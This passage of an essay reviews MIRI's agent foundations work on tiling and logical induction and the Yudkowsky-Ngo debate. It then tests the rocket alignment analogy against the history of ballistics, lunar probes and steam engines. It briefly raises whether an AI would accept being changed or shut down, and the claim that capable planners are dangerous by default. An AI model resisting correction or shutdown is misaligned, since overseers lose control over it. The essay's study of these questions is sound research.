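In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible situation. It is easy to prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the two are equally good if rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single enormous decision and never has to trust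 anyone.

In the other version, the agent decides what to do one situation at a time, which is more realistic but can leave its decisions poorly coordinated. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses one again. It gets $10 if both presses were green, $5 if both were red and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again, although green twice would have been better. Such an agent may want to turn itself into the other kind. To prove that it won't, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces a coordination problem like this one. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what they wanted to explain. They also try weaker assumptions, but describe all these results as sketches.

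### How can a reasoner be unsure about mathematics?

When Soares wrote that the best theories of rational agency left no room for doubt about unproven theorems, he meant probability theory in particular. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it had never calculated any digits of π.

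In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues dealt with this problem by imagining a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process of deduction proves theorems, while traders buy and sell using strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

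Suppose a computer program never outputs a number above 100. For each input n, the statement "the output for n is at most 100" is a theorem, but it takes a long time to prove. If the market keeps pricing these statements at 90 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy the next. The trader makes 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at stake. The criterion rules this out because it could go on forever, so the prices have to rise towards a dollar. In the long run, the market will give each new statement a probability near 1 well before anyone proves it.

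Similar arguments give many other results. If no quick method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices without any opinion on the mathematics. If two statements contradict each other and their prices add up to $1.20, the trader can sell a share of each and never have to pay out more than $1.

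Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. They showed that for any one trader, there are always prices at which its trades gain almost nothing. They combined the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more each day, and set prices so that it could not profit.

The market can also price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this share on day n will be below 80 cents". If the price that day is below 80 cents, the statement is true and the share is worth buying. Otherwise, the statement is false and the share is worth selling. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no quick trader can tell which side it is on.

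The result most relevant to tiling concerns trust in one's own later beliefs. Very roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the reasoner learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of something, it becomes at least about 95% sure of it now. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting its own proofs in general, and this property is a close probabilistic substitute for that trust.

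Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, some proposed as early as 1950. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, two of the seventeen, and proved that it had ten others as a result. That so many properties followed from a single condition is good evidence that they had found a natural definition. In a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they emphasise that a reasoner of this kind outpaces the deductive process it learns from.

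However, they called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is very slow, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with random numbers, the result would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. So even if we know that a reasoner satisfies the criterion, we can't infer what it believes on any particular day.

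### Did either result do what calculus did?

The comparison implies that results in agent foundations should be judged by whether they make some further problem solvable. Calculus was valuable because people could use it in later calculations, such as finding how long a rocket takes to reach the Moon when its speed keeps changing.

Logical induction partly meets this standard. Before 2016, researchers had a list of desired properties and some proofs that certain ones were incompatible. Afterwards, they had a definition and a worked example, and they could state precisely what it means for a reasoner with limited time to trust its future beliefs.

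But the paper offers much less on the next problem, which was how such a reasoner should act. The algorithm does not choose actions, or even what to think about. To decide between two actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of them. If the agent is a fixed program, it will take only one, and its taking the other is mathematically impossible. Good mathematicians can often reason sensibly about impossible cases. For example, they might say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind that theorists have ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues considered it unclear whether their algorithm does anything similar.

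Tiling has moved more slowly. Twelve years passed between the Löbian obstacle and the sketches in *Understanding Trust*, and the two theorems described above do not use logical induction. Demski and colleagues take the agent's probabilities as given. If logical induction were as important to tiling as calculus was to orbits, one would expect the theorems to need it.

They hope tiling theorems will eventually help with other kinds of trust, such as whether people have good reason to trust an AI, and whether an AI would be content to let people change it or shut it down. They say the theorems still have "a long way to go" before yielding much practical advice.

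### A theory like gravity or a theory like probability?

This way of judging the research assumes that a good theory soon proves useful for something else. Yudkowsky has argued that some good theories should not have to pass such a test. He debated the point in late 2021 with Richard Ngo, a researcher who had joined OpenAI that year. They were discussing Yudkowsky's view that an AI capable of plans with very large effects must be reasoning about consequences in a way that makes it dangerous by default. Ngo asked what this theory had predicted in advance.

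Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was treating two kinds of theory as one. Newtonian gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to predict where Neptune would be. Probability theory is a way to organise one's reasoning, and people who look for a similar prediction from it struggle and end up naming something like the central limit theorem, which is mathematics rather than a discovery about the world. Yudkowsky thought that for a theory of this kind, one should ask how we know that some real thing is close to the abstraction. He compared demanding an impressive prediction to asking Newton to show that calculus had already produced something valuable, instead of asking why calculus applies to planets.

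Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, from which Soros might claim to derive many predictions that nobody else could check. Ideally, Ngo said, Yudkowsky would explain the whole theory. Since that was difficult, advance predictions could substitute, much as asking people to bet tests whether they mean what they say. Ngo agreed that calculus does not need such questioning, because its use in mechanics is so clearly defined that there is little room for confusion. He put the theory of evolution about halfway between reflexivity and calculus, and noted how easily people go wrong when they apply it to culture.

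Yudkowsky is right that it would be silly to reject probability theory because it hasn't led to the discovery of a planet. But Ngo's request was also reasonable, because Yudkowsky's theory had consequences for what real AI systems would do, and Ngo could not derive them himself.

Tiling and logical induction easily pass Ngo's first test, because they have exact definitions and anyone with the training can check the proofs. They do much worse on Yudkowsky's question, because nobody has shown that the AI systems people build are close to a logical inductor or to an agent that acts on proofs. The theory the two men were arguing about is about real AI systems, but it does not follow from any of these theorems.

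The rocket comparison obscures the difference between mathematical tools and facts about the world, since Beth's world lacks both calculus and a theory of gravity. Calculus alone would not have told Alfonso how far ahead of the Moon to aim, because people had to learn from observation how gravity weakens with distance. MIRI's published results are more like calculus. Even if they are excellent mathematics, someone would still have to find the equivalent of the law of gravity for AI alignment.

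### What happened to the programme

Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their own alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough for them to pursue. In its 2024 strategy statements, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and called on governments to halt development of the most advanced AI.

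This could mean that the programme ran out of time or that it was mistaken, and the evidence is mixed. MIRI's stated reason is a lack of time. In 2015, Soares wrote that MIRI's research team had only three people and far more open problems than it could tackle. By his account, chess took forty-six years even after Shannon had settled what a perfect player would do. The nine years from logical induction to *Understanding Trust* are not long by comparison.

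Yudkowsky and Soares had no direction they wanted to pursue. People who have only run out of time can usually say what they would do with more of it, so this suggests that the two had lost confidence in their choice of problems, though not in the need for a solution. The view within MIRI was still that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing anyone could do, and that the best way to find a promising direction was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches. Soares had admitted years earlier that the early rocket theorists might not have been able to tell calculus from the aether. The simplest reading is that MIRI still believed in the comparison but no longer believed that it had found the equivalent of calculus for alignment.

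The programme could also have been mistaken in a more basic way, if a theory of ideal agents tells us little about trained neural networks. Ngo returned to this question in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research. He thinks that both MIRI and Paul Christiano, who argued for working on AI built by known methods, saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AI from scratch. On that assumption, the theory lost most of its purpose once it became clear that companies would build powerful AI from neural networks. But Ngo is now enthusiastic about agent foundations because, he points out, people could build an AI without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of intelligence to align it.

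Ngo is partly right about MIRI. Soares did expect any highly reliable AI to need at least some parts that people built from the ground up to be safe and transparent. But he also said the research should be useful whatever the design, which is close to Ngo's own position. Ngo is less convincing when he takes Soares's question about simpler challenges as a sign that MIRI did not choose its research for its effect on the balance between alignment and AI capabilities, because one of Soares's filters excluded problems that ordinary capabilities research would probably solve anyway.

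Several groups continue foundational work. Dovetail works on agent foundations. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, looks for formal explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does. Such explanations might let researchers estimate how often the network will do something too rare to show up in tests. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 to fund outside researchers, including theorists in fields such as computational complexity and game theory.

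The Alignment Research Center starts from the networks that people train, so it does not have to show afterwards that its theory applies to them. Ngo's proposal faces that difficulty because logical induction describes a reasoner whose traders can examine every price, while a trained network consists of numerical weights in which nobody has identified anything like a market. To apply such a theory to a network, researchers would have to find out, largely by experiment, which of the network's computations correspond to beliefs and goals.

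## Did theory guide gunnery and spaceflight as the comparison assumes?

For about two centuries, gunners also had elegant theories from mathematicians that did not work for an ordinary cannon. Rocket engineers, by contrast, inherited a theory of motion in space that was more than two hundred years old. This history differs from the dialogue, in which people understand cannonballs but not rockets.

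### The gunner's question

A gunner wants to know how far a shot will go at each angle of the barrel. Bombardiers had been keeping private notes on their own guns since the fifteenth century, according to *Gunnery and the Struggle for the New Science (1537-1687)* (France, 2014). The people who tried to calculate the range mathematically started from Aristotle's theory. According to *Euler's work on ballistics* (Barrow-Green, 2018), this theory held that a cannonball flies in a straight line until it loses its impetus and then drops straight to the ground.

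In 1537, the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia proposed that a cannonball travels in a straight line, then along an arc of a circle, then straight down. He claimed that a gun shoots farthest at 45 degrees and promised tables that would let gunners fire accurately at any angle.

Galileo found a better curve by experiment. He let an inked bronze ball roll down a slope and off the edge of a table, and measured where it marked the floor. By varying the ball's speed and the height of the drop, he worked out that its path was a parabola, and he published the result in 1638. In modern terms, a ball that leaves at speed v and angle θ keeps its horizontal speed while gravity pulls it down, so on level ground it lands at a distance

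R = (v²/g) sin 2θ.

The range is greatest at 45 degrees, as Tartaglia had said. The formula also let gunners work out the range at every other angle from a single test shot at 45 degrees, which gives v²/g. If the test shot goes 2,000 metres, a shot at 15 degrees should go 1,000.

Galileo knew that air resistance would distort the parabola at high speed. He thought this hardly mattered in practice, because gunners would use the tables for mortars, which throw heavy shells slowly with a small charge of powder. He was about right for mortars. But Samuel Sturmy's *The Mariner's Magazine* still used the three-part path in 1669, after Galileo's death. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton concluded that a fluid's resistance to a moving body grows with the square of the body's speed.

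A. Rupert Hall, whose *Ballistics in the Seventeenth Century* (1952) is still the standard work, thought science was useless to gunners until the nineteenth century. In his view, writers of gunnery books added theory as a "scientific veneer" to attract rulers and generals as patrons. France grants that Hall was right about practice "in a narrow sense", but she rejects his account of the writers' motives. She argues that they knew their curves were idealised and hoped to bring theory and practice together by experiment. For example, Edmond Halley encouraged Newton and John Wallis to work out the effect of the air, and tested guns to find the conditions in which real shots came closest to a parabola.

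France's other argument, that the problem of the cannonball was central to the development of classical mechanics, is more relevant to the comparison. If she is right, gunnery did more for theory in this period than theory did for gunnery. People already had powerful guns that they could not aim well, which gave theorists a definite problem to work on. The rockets in Beth's world might likewise have been more useful to its theorists than she suggests.

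### What Robins measured

Benjamin Robins, an English mathematician, changed the study of gunnery with *New Principles of Gunnery* (1742). Until then, according to Steele's biographical article *Robins, Benjamin* (2004), Galileo's theory was the only practical one, and it was practical only for slow mortars.

Robins needed to know how fast a bullet was moving, but no clock of his time could measure such a short flight. He invented the ballistic pendulum, a heavy hanging plate with a block of wood on it. A bullet buries itself in the wood and the pendulum swings back, pulling out a ribbon that records the length of the swing. arc.id.au's *Benjamin Robins on Ballistics* sets out his calculation in modern notation. In one trial, a 38-gram ball raised the point of impact by 4.9 centimetres. The speed of the pendulum just after the impact must have been

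V = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.049) = 0.98 m/s.

After the impact, the ball and pendulum together have the same momentum as the ball had alone. The pendulum behaved like a mass of 19 kilograms at the point of impact, which made the ball and pendulum together about 505 times as heavy as the ball. The ball had therefore been moving about 505 times as fast as the two moved together after the impact, at 495 m/s. Robins made a small mistake in treating the swing, and correcting it brings the speed to 508 m/s.

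Robins placed the pendulum at different distances from the gun to measure how quickly the air slowed a bullet. The average speeds were 509 m/s at 7.6 metres and 472 m/s at 22.9 metres. To lose that much speed in 15 metres, a bullet must meet a resistance of about 120 times its own weight. Robins calculated that Newton's law gave a resistance of only 50 times its weight.

Galileo's formula ignores air resistance, so the ranges it predicts are far too long. It gives a musket ball fired at 518 m/s a maximum range of 518² ÷ 9.81, or about 27 kilometres, but Robins cited reports that such shots went about 800 metres. For a cannon that fired 24-pound balls, the formula gave 26 kilometres, and the real range was under 5.

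Robins's results contradicted Newton's law of air resistance but not his laws of motion. Robins used the laws of motion to calculate a bullet's speed from the swing of the pendulum it struck, and the force of air resistance from the bullet's loss of speed. Newton had measured resistance only on slow bodies, and his law of resistance fails as a projectile approaches the speed of sound. Only experiments could have shown this. A theory of AI tested only on weak systems could fail on stronger ones in the same way.

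Robins also noticed that bullets curve to the left or right, and attributed this to their spin. Leonhard Euler, a far greater mathematician, disagreed and blamed irregularities in the bullets' shape. Robins was right, and physicists now call this the Magnus effect.

### What changed after Robins

In 1745, Euler published a German translation of Robins's book, adding so much commentary that it had nearly five times as many pages. In 1753, he gave the first complete analysis of motion through a resisting medium. He calculated the path in small steps and drew up tables of range, height, speed and flight time. As Barrow-Green notes, Euler still assumed that resistance grows with the square of the speed, which Robins had shown to be badly wrong for fast shots. Henning von Graevenitz, a German infantry officer, used Euler's method to produce a complete set of tables in 1764.

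Steele's *Muskets and Pendulums* calls the work of Robins and Euler a scientific revolution. Artillery schools taught Robins's ballistics in Piedmont from the 1760s, in France and England from the 1770s, and in Austria and Prussia by the 1790s. Napoleon wrote a twelve-page summary of it as a young officer. Robins also recommended that gunners fire shot only fast enough to destroy the target. According to Steele, Robins's proposal for a new naval gun based on this idea helped inspire the carronade of 1778.

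This is a good reason to doubt Hall's claim that science was useless to gunnery until the nineteenth century, but it doesn't count against his view of the seventeenth century. The carronade is stronger evidence than the lectures, because an academy can teach ballistics for decades before its graduates shoot more accurately. Infantry kept using smoothbore muskets, whose bullets strayed at random, until the second half of the nineteenth century. Steele attributes this to the difficulty of making good rifles and to slow military bureaucracies, rather than to ignorance of how the bullets flew.

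Even so, more than a century passed between Galileo's parabola and Robins's measurements, though every state in Europe cared about gunnery. *Benjamin Robins*, an article on how slowly his ideas spread, argues that the delay was partly due to people's reluctance to give up the parabola's simple, beautiful geometry. Anyone who judges alignment research by the elegance of its theorems risks the same mistake.

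### A theory waiting for rockets

With spaceflight, the theory came first. Newton described something very like Beth's cannonball problem in a companion to the *Principia*, published in 1728 after his death. He imagined firing projectiles from a mountaintop faster and faster until one went all the way round the Earth. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in 1957, 270 years after the *Principia*.

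What engineers lacked was a rocket that could go fast enough. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation for this in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. If it has mass m and throws out a small mass dm at speed c, its own speed rises by c dm/m. As it burns fuel it gets lighter, so each kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the last. Adding up all the small gains gives

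Δv = c ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass with its fuel and m₁ its mass without. William Moore, who taught at Woolwich, had analysed the motion of military rockets in a similar way in the 1810s.

A rocket burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen can expel its exhaust at about 4.4 km/s. To gain the 11.186 km/s needed to escape the Earth, it must start with e^(11.186/4.4), or 12.7, times its empty mass, even ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the burn. Fuel then makes up 92% of the weight at launch. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, the ratio is about 270, and no one could build a single-stage rocket like that. Tsiolkovsky proposed hydrogen and oxygen because he saw that gunpowder and similar fuels gave too little energy.

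The rocket equation comes from the same mechanics that engineers use to aim rockets, although the equation itself doesn't give a direction. A civilisation without that mechanics could still discover by experiment that lighter rockets and faster exhausts work better, but it would have trouble knowing whether it was 10% short of the Moon or hopelessly far off.

In 1925, the German engineer Walter Hohmann worked out a fuel-efficient route between two orbits. To travel to the Moon this way, a spacecraft circling the Earth at, for example, an altitude of 200 km and a speed of 7.8 km/s fires its engine to reach 10.9 km/s. This stretches its path into a long ellipse that touches the Moon's orbit on the opposite side of the Earth from the burn, and the spacecraft coasts there in about five days. If we ignore the Moon's gravity, a second burn at that point would put the spacecraft into the same orbit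 around the Earth as the Moon.

The burn must be timed so that the spacecraft and the Moon arrive at the same point together. The spacecraft travels 180 degrees around the Earth while the Moon travels 66, so the burn has to happen when the Moon is 114 degrees ahead. At that moment, the Earth hides the Moon from the spacecraft. Beth, a character in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", suspects that reaching the Moon may not involve pointing the rocket at it, and she is right for this route.

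One reader of the dialogue remarked that a spacecraft in orbit can reach the Moon by pointing at it as it rises. This isn't a bad rule of thumb, because in this example moonrise comes less than three minutes after the right moment to burn. But in that time the spacecraft moves another 11 degrees around the Earth. Burning at moonrise therefore turns its elliptical path by the same angle, which puts the far end about 75,000 km from the Moon.

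### Thirty-six attempts to reach the Moon

Engineers therefore knew how to plot a course long before they tried to follow one. Siddiqi (2018), in *Beyond Earth*, a NASA chronicle, lists every uncrewed probe that any country tried to send into deep space. From August 1958 to Luna 9, which made the first landing that a spacecraft survived, in February 1966, the list includes 36 Soviet and American attempts to hit, pass, orbit or land on the Moon. This count leaves out test flights, such as those of dummy landers, and Zond 3, a Soviet planetary probe that photographed the Moon on its way past. Sorted by what went wrong, the attempts look like this:

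| Outcome | American | Soviet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher failed | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| The spacecraft failed on the way or at the Moon | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidance or trajectory was wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The mission achieved its main aim | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All attempts | 15 | 21 | 36 |

The borders between these categories are a little arbitrary. During the launch of the first probe named Pioneer, an accelerometer error shut down one stage ten seconds early. That is a guidance fault in a sense, but it appears under launchers because the probe never got fast enough for its aim to matter. Pioneer IV counts as a trajectory failure because it passed too far from the Moon for its light sensor to work, although it sent back useful radiation measurements.

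All seven attempts in 1958 failed because of the launcher. On the first Soviet attempt, pressure oscillations in a booster's combustion chamber shook the rocket to pieces after 93 seconds. Engineers proposed reducing the thrust at a critical moment, but the next rocket also shook apart. The third survived the vibrations but failed because a seal in a pump gave way. The engineers were working by trial and error, and celestial mechanics could not have predicted the pump failure.

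Pioneer III, launched in December 1958, shows how little room for error there was. Its main engine ran out of propellant four seconds early, leaving the probe about 1,030 km/h (less than 3%) short of escape velocity. It climbed to 102,322 km, roughly a quarter of the way to the Moon, and fell back.

The count makes aiming look easier than it was, because it includes rockets that exploded before their aim could matter. A fairer comparison uses only the 17 probes that set off for the Moon. Five of those failed because of guidance or trajectory, six failed because of other spacecraft faults, and six succeeded. Aiming was still a serious problem for people who had the complete theory.

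### Missing the Moon with Newton's laws in hand

The Soviet Union aimed to hit the Moon with Luna 1, launched in January 1959. An error in a ground antenna that sent guidance signals to the rocket let the upper stage burn too long, and the probe left too fast. The probe had no engine, so nobody could correct its course. It missed the Moon's surface by about 6,400 km, according to *Luna E-1 #1*, an online chronicle entry. It became the first human-made object to escape the Earth's gravity.

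Later probes could make a mid-course correction. Radio stations on the ground tracked the probe's position and speed for some hours, and engineers calculated where it would pass the Moon. They then worked out the small change in speed needed to bring it to the right place, and radioed the probe to turn to a certain angle and fire its engine for a certain time. If we ignore the way gravity bends the path, a sideways push of 10 m/s moves the arrival point by 1,440 km when made 40 hours before arrival, but by only 144 km when made 4 hours before. Engineers therefore wanted to correct early, but correcting too early left them with less tracking data and a poorer estimate of the error.

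A correction can also make things worse. In January 1962, the launcher gave the American probe Ranger 3 too much speed. Engineers sent a correction, but a sign error in the commands, or in how the spacecraft interpreted them, made it turn the wrong way before firing. It missed the Moon by about 37,000 km. Two Soviet probes also missed because their corrections failed. Luna 4 did not make its correction in 1963, and in 1965 Luna 6's engine did not shut off after a mistaken command, so the probe passed about 160,000 km from the Moon.

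The five guidance and trajectory failures came from an antenna problem, engines that burned for too long, a wrong sign and faulty commands, not from a gap in the theory of gravity. Beth's engineers could make all of these mistakes too, and they also don't know where to aim.

Mid-course correction also helps show how much theory a crew needs to steer. It meant that engineers didn't need a perfect launch, as in the story about the trip to Mars. But they used the theory of gravity twice in each correction, first to predict the probe's path over the next two days from a few hours of tracking, and then to calculate the push. Without the theory, they could have seen where a probe was, but they wouldn't have known whether it was off course.

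### Did people reach the Moon on the second attempt?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue wrote that humanity reached the Moon's surface with a spacecraft on the second attempt and with people on the first. The commenter took this as a sign that people can solve hard technical problems without much trial and error.

Luna 2, which hit the Moon in September 1959, was the eleventh attempt to send something there and the sixth Soviet probe meant to hit the surface. The public heard of Luna 1 and Luna 2 but not of the other four because, as Siddiqi notes, the Soviet Union did not acknowledge missions that failed to reach Earth orbit.

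A narrower version of the claim is true. Once the rocket worked, Soviet engineers missed the Moon only once before hitting it. Luna 1, the first Soviet probe to escape the Earth, missed, and Luna 2, the second, hit the Moon without any mid-course correction. This record is impressive, and about what one would expect if the engineers already had the theory and only had to fix the equipment.

The commenter is right that the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, with Apollo 11 in July 1969. But by then several uncrewed probes had landed there, Apollo 8's crew had orbited the Moon, and Apollo 10's crew had rehearsed most of the descent. The commenter did allow for trial and error on easier problems. Here, engineers could divide the journey into stages and fail at most of them without killing anyone on the way to the Moon.

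### Fuels, metals and everything else

The Conjecture post that extends the rocket analogy claims that Newtonian mechanics was not enough, and the launcher failures are good evidence for this. The post also claims that many of the other problems were at least as difficult as the theoretical ones.

Chemists used theory to decide where to look for rocket fuels, but they still had to test one mixture after another. A fuel has to hold enough energy to lift the rocket and still be stable enough not to explode on the ground. In the 1920s and 1930s, chemists tried oxidisers such as tetranitromethane, which sometimes exploded and took off fingers. They also tried liquids that contain both the fuel and the oxidiser in a single molecule, but mostly gave up on them because the energetic ones tended to explode unpredictably.

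The post's other main example is weaker. It describes tiles and carbon composites that had to survive temperatures from about −155 to 1,650 °C, but engineers developed these for the Space Shuttle, which never went to the Moon. Apollo used a simpler heat shield that charred and wore away. The general point still holds, because a returning capsule needs some kind of heat shield and engineers cannot work out how to make one from orbital mechanics alone.

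The post also considers what people at different dates could have done to reach the Moon. In 1930, they had most of the basic science but little that was specific to rockets. In 1800, they might have guessed that they would need better chemistry, materials and orbital mechanics, without knowing which problems mattered. It would have been a mistake to scold chemists for trying to freeze gases instead of working on the Moon, since liquid oxygen later turned out to be essential. In 1400, people would have needed to invent systematic science first.

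This makes the original comparison less useful as a guide to what to fund. Beth assumes that her world already has the rockets and is missing one thing, while somebody in 1800 was missing a dozen things and could not have ranked them. Several readers of the post complained that they could not tell what the fuels and alloys corresponded to in AI alignment, and the post does not really explain this. It advises that theory, engineering and the study of neural networks are all reasonable to work on, which is sensible but would rule out very little.

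### Could rocketry have gone ahead without Newton?

The engineers who sent probes to the Moon knew where it would be and how a probe would move, yet they failed 30 times out of 36, mostly for reasons unrelated to aiming. This counts against the view that a correct theory of alignment would be enough to make the first powerful AI safe. But nobody ever built a Moon rocket without knowing mechanics, so the lunar record can't show how much the theory helped. Engineers without it might have failed all 36 times, or they might have caught up after a few extra misses.

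We can still argue for either outcome. The optimistic case is that builders would have learned a good deal from their rockets. The first probe named Pioneer rose to nearly 115,000 km and fell back to Earth after 43 hours. Even before any probe hit a target, anyone who tracked a few flights like that could have plotted how a probe slows as it climbs and worked out from that how gravity weakens with distance, which is most of what Alfonso needs to aim ahead of the Moon.

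Gunnery is the closest real case of people aiming powerful machines without an adequate theory, and it is less encouraging. Gunners could fire as often as their powder allowed, see where each shot landed and adjust the next, which was enough to batter down a wall. But in two centuries of firing this way, they did not learn how strongly the air slowed a cannonball. When Robins measured this, he relied on Newton's laws to interpret the swing of his pendulum.

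## What do steam power, flight and alchemy suggest about building before understanding?

Other builders who lacked an adequate theory did much better than the gunners. People who think engineers can build first and understand later usually point to steam engines and aircraft. Both examples came up in a well-known argument about machine learning five years before ChatGPT.

### The alchemy quarrel of 2017

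In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an old paper of theirs. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers didn't know why the things they built worked. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training.

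In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemy gets practical results. They weren't asking researchers to slow down, and they cared less about mathematical theory than about controlled experiments like those in physics. They complained that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks, or "trying things until they work". A correction in the same post shows why controlled experiments matter. Rahimi had cited a training run that failed after a small change in how the computer rounded numbers as evidence that the standard training method was unstable. A colleague then traced the failure to an ordinary bug. The change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht stood by their other examples.

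Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that engineers have almost always built things before theorists understood them, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it becomes useful. He likened complaining that practice had outrun theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with better proofs, although the networks worked.

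In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that "alchemical approaches are important" and asked for simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts knew by intuition. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which mattered. He thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to develop that way.

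Some of LeCun's examples are weak, though he has a better case with steam and flight. Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes by 1608, but Johannes Kepler explained them in 1611 and used his theory to design a better one. Radio did come before information theory, as LeCun says, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had implied that radio waves exist about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

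### From Newcomen to Carnot

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in England. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Natural philosophers had discovered in the previous century that the atmosphere presses on everything with considerable force, but nobody had a theory of how heat does work.

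Engineers improved the engine by measuring it. John Smeaton built an experimental engine around 1770 and varied its parts and settings one at a time, much as Rahimi would later recommend for algorithms. Watt, repairing a model Newcomen engine in Glasgow, found that it used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. Most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, because the cold water used to condense the steam chilled it at every stroke. In 1765, he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

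Engineers rated these engines by the work they did per bushel of coal, in foot-pounds (one foot-pound lifts one pound by one foot). Newcomen engines that Smeaton surveyed in 1769 averaged about 5.6 million. Watt's did more than 20 million, and in 1835 an engine in Cornwall reached 125 million in a trial. In modern terms, the share of the coal's energy turned into useful work had risen from 0.6% to about 12%.

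Carnot published his theory in 1824, five years after Watt died. He showed that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates. In modern notation, the highest possible efficiency is

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can't do better than 1 − 313/373, or 16%. With steam at 180 °C, the limit is 31%. This helps explain why Cornish engineers had done well with high-pressure steam, which is hotter, but they had adopted it without Carnot's help. Carnot also believed that heat was a fluid that engines never use up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected this around 1850, when they stated the first two laws of thermodynamics.

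LeCun is right about steam. Over more than a century, engineers made their engines twenty times better without a theory of heat. Later engineers could use the theory to calculate how much improvement was left, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine close to Carnot's ideal.

### What made boilers safe

High-pressure boilers also exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. People disagreed about the cause, and one popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s, a committee of the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used government money to burst boilers on purpose. It found no explosive hydrogen, and showed that a gradual rise in steam pressure could burst a boiler violently.

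In 1852, Congress required inspectors to test boilers on passenger steamboats at one and a half times their working pressure, but explosions continued. In 1865, a boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, which had recently been hastily repaired, and killed more than 1,100 people on the Mississippi. The law didn't cover factories. In 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. A crack had grown where two plates overlapped, hidden from inspectors. Massachusetts adopted rules for boiler design two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code, known as the 1914 edition.

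The most important calculation in such a code is simple. Imagine slicing a cylindrical boiler of radius r and length L in half lengthwise. Steam at pressure p pushes the halves apart with a force of 2rLp. The metal along the two cut edges, of thickness t, has to hold them together, so the stress in it is

σ = pr/t.

In a boiler 1.5 metres across, with plates 10 millimetres thick and steam at 0.7 megapascals (about seven times atmospheric pressure), the stress in the plates is 52.5 megapascals. Steel plate of the time broke at about 380 megapascals, and a riveted seam might be 70% as strong. The boiler could therefore hold about five times its working pressure, the margin the 1914 code required.

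The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, the inspectors' own organisation, says North America had 1,300 to 1,400 boiler explosions a year around 1910. In the ten years from 1992 to 2001, it recorded 127 deaths from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels. The Brockton explosion had killed almost half as many people in one day. The codes were only part of the reason for the improvement, because factories also switched to electric motors and manufacturers learned to make better steel and to weld it.

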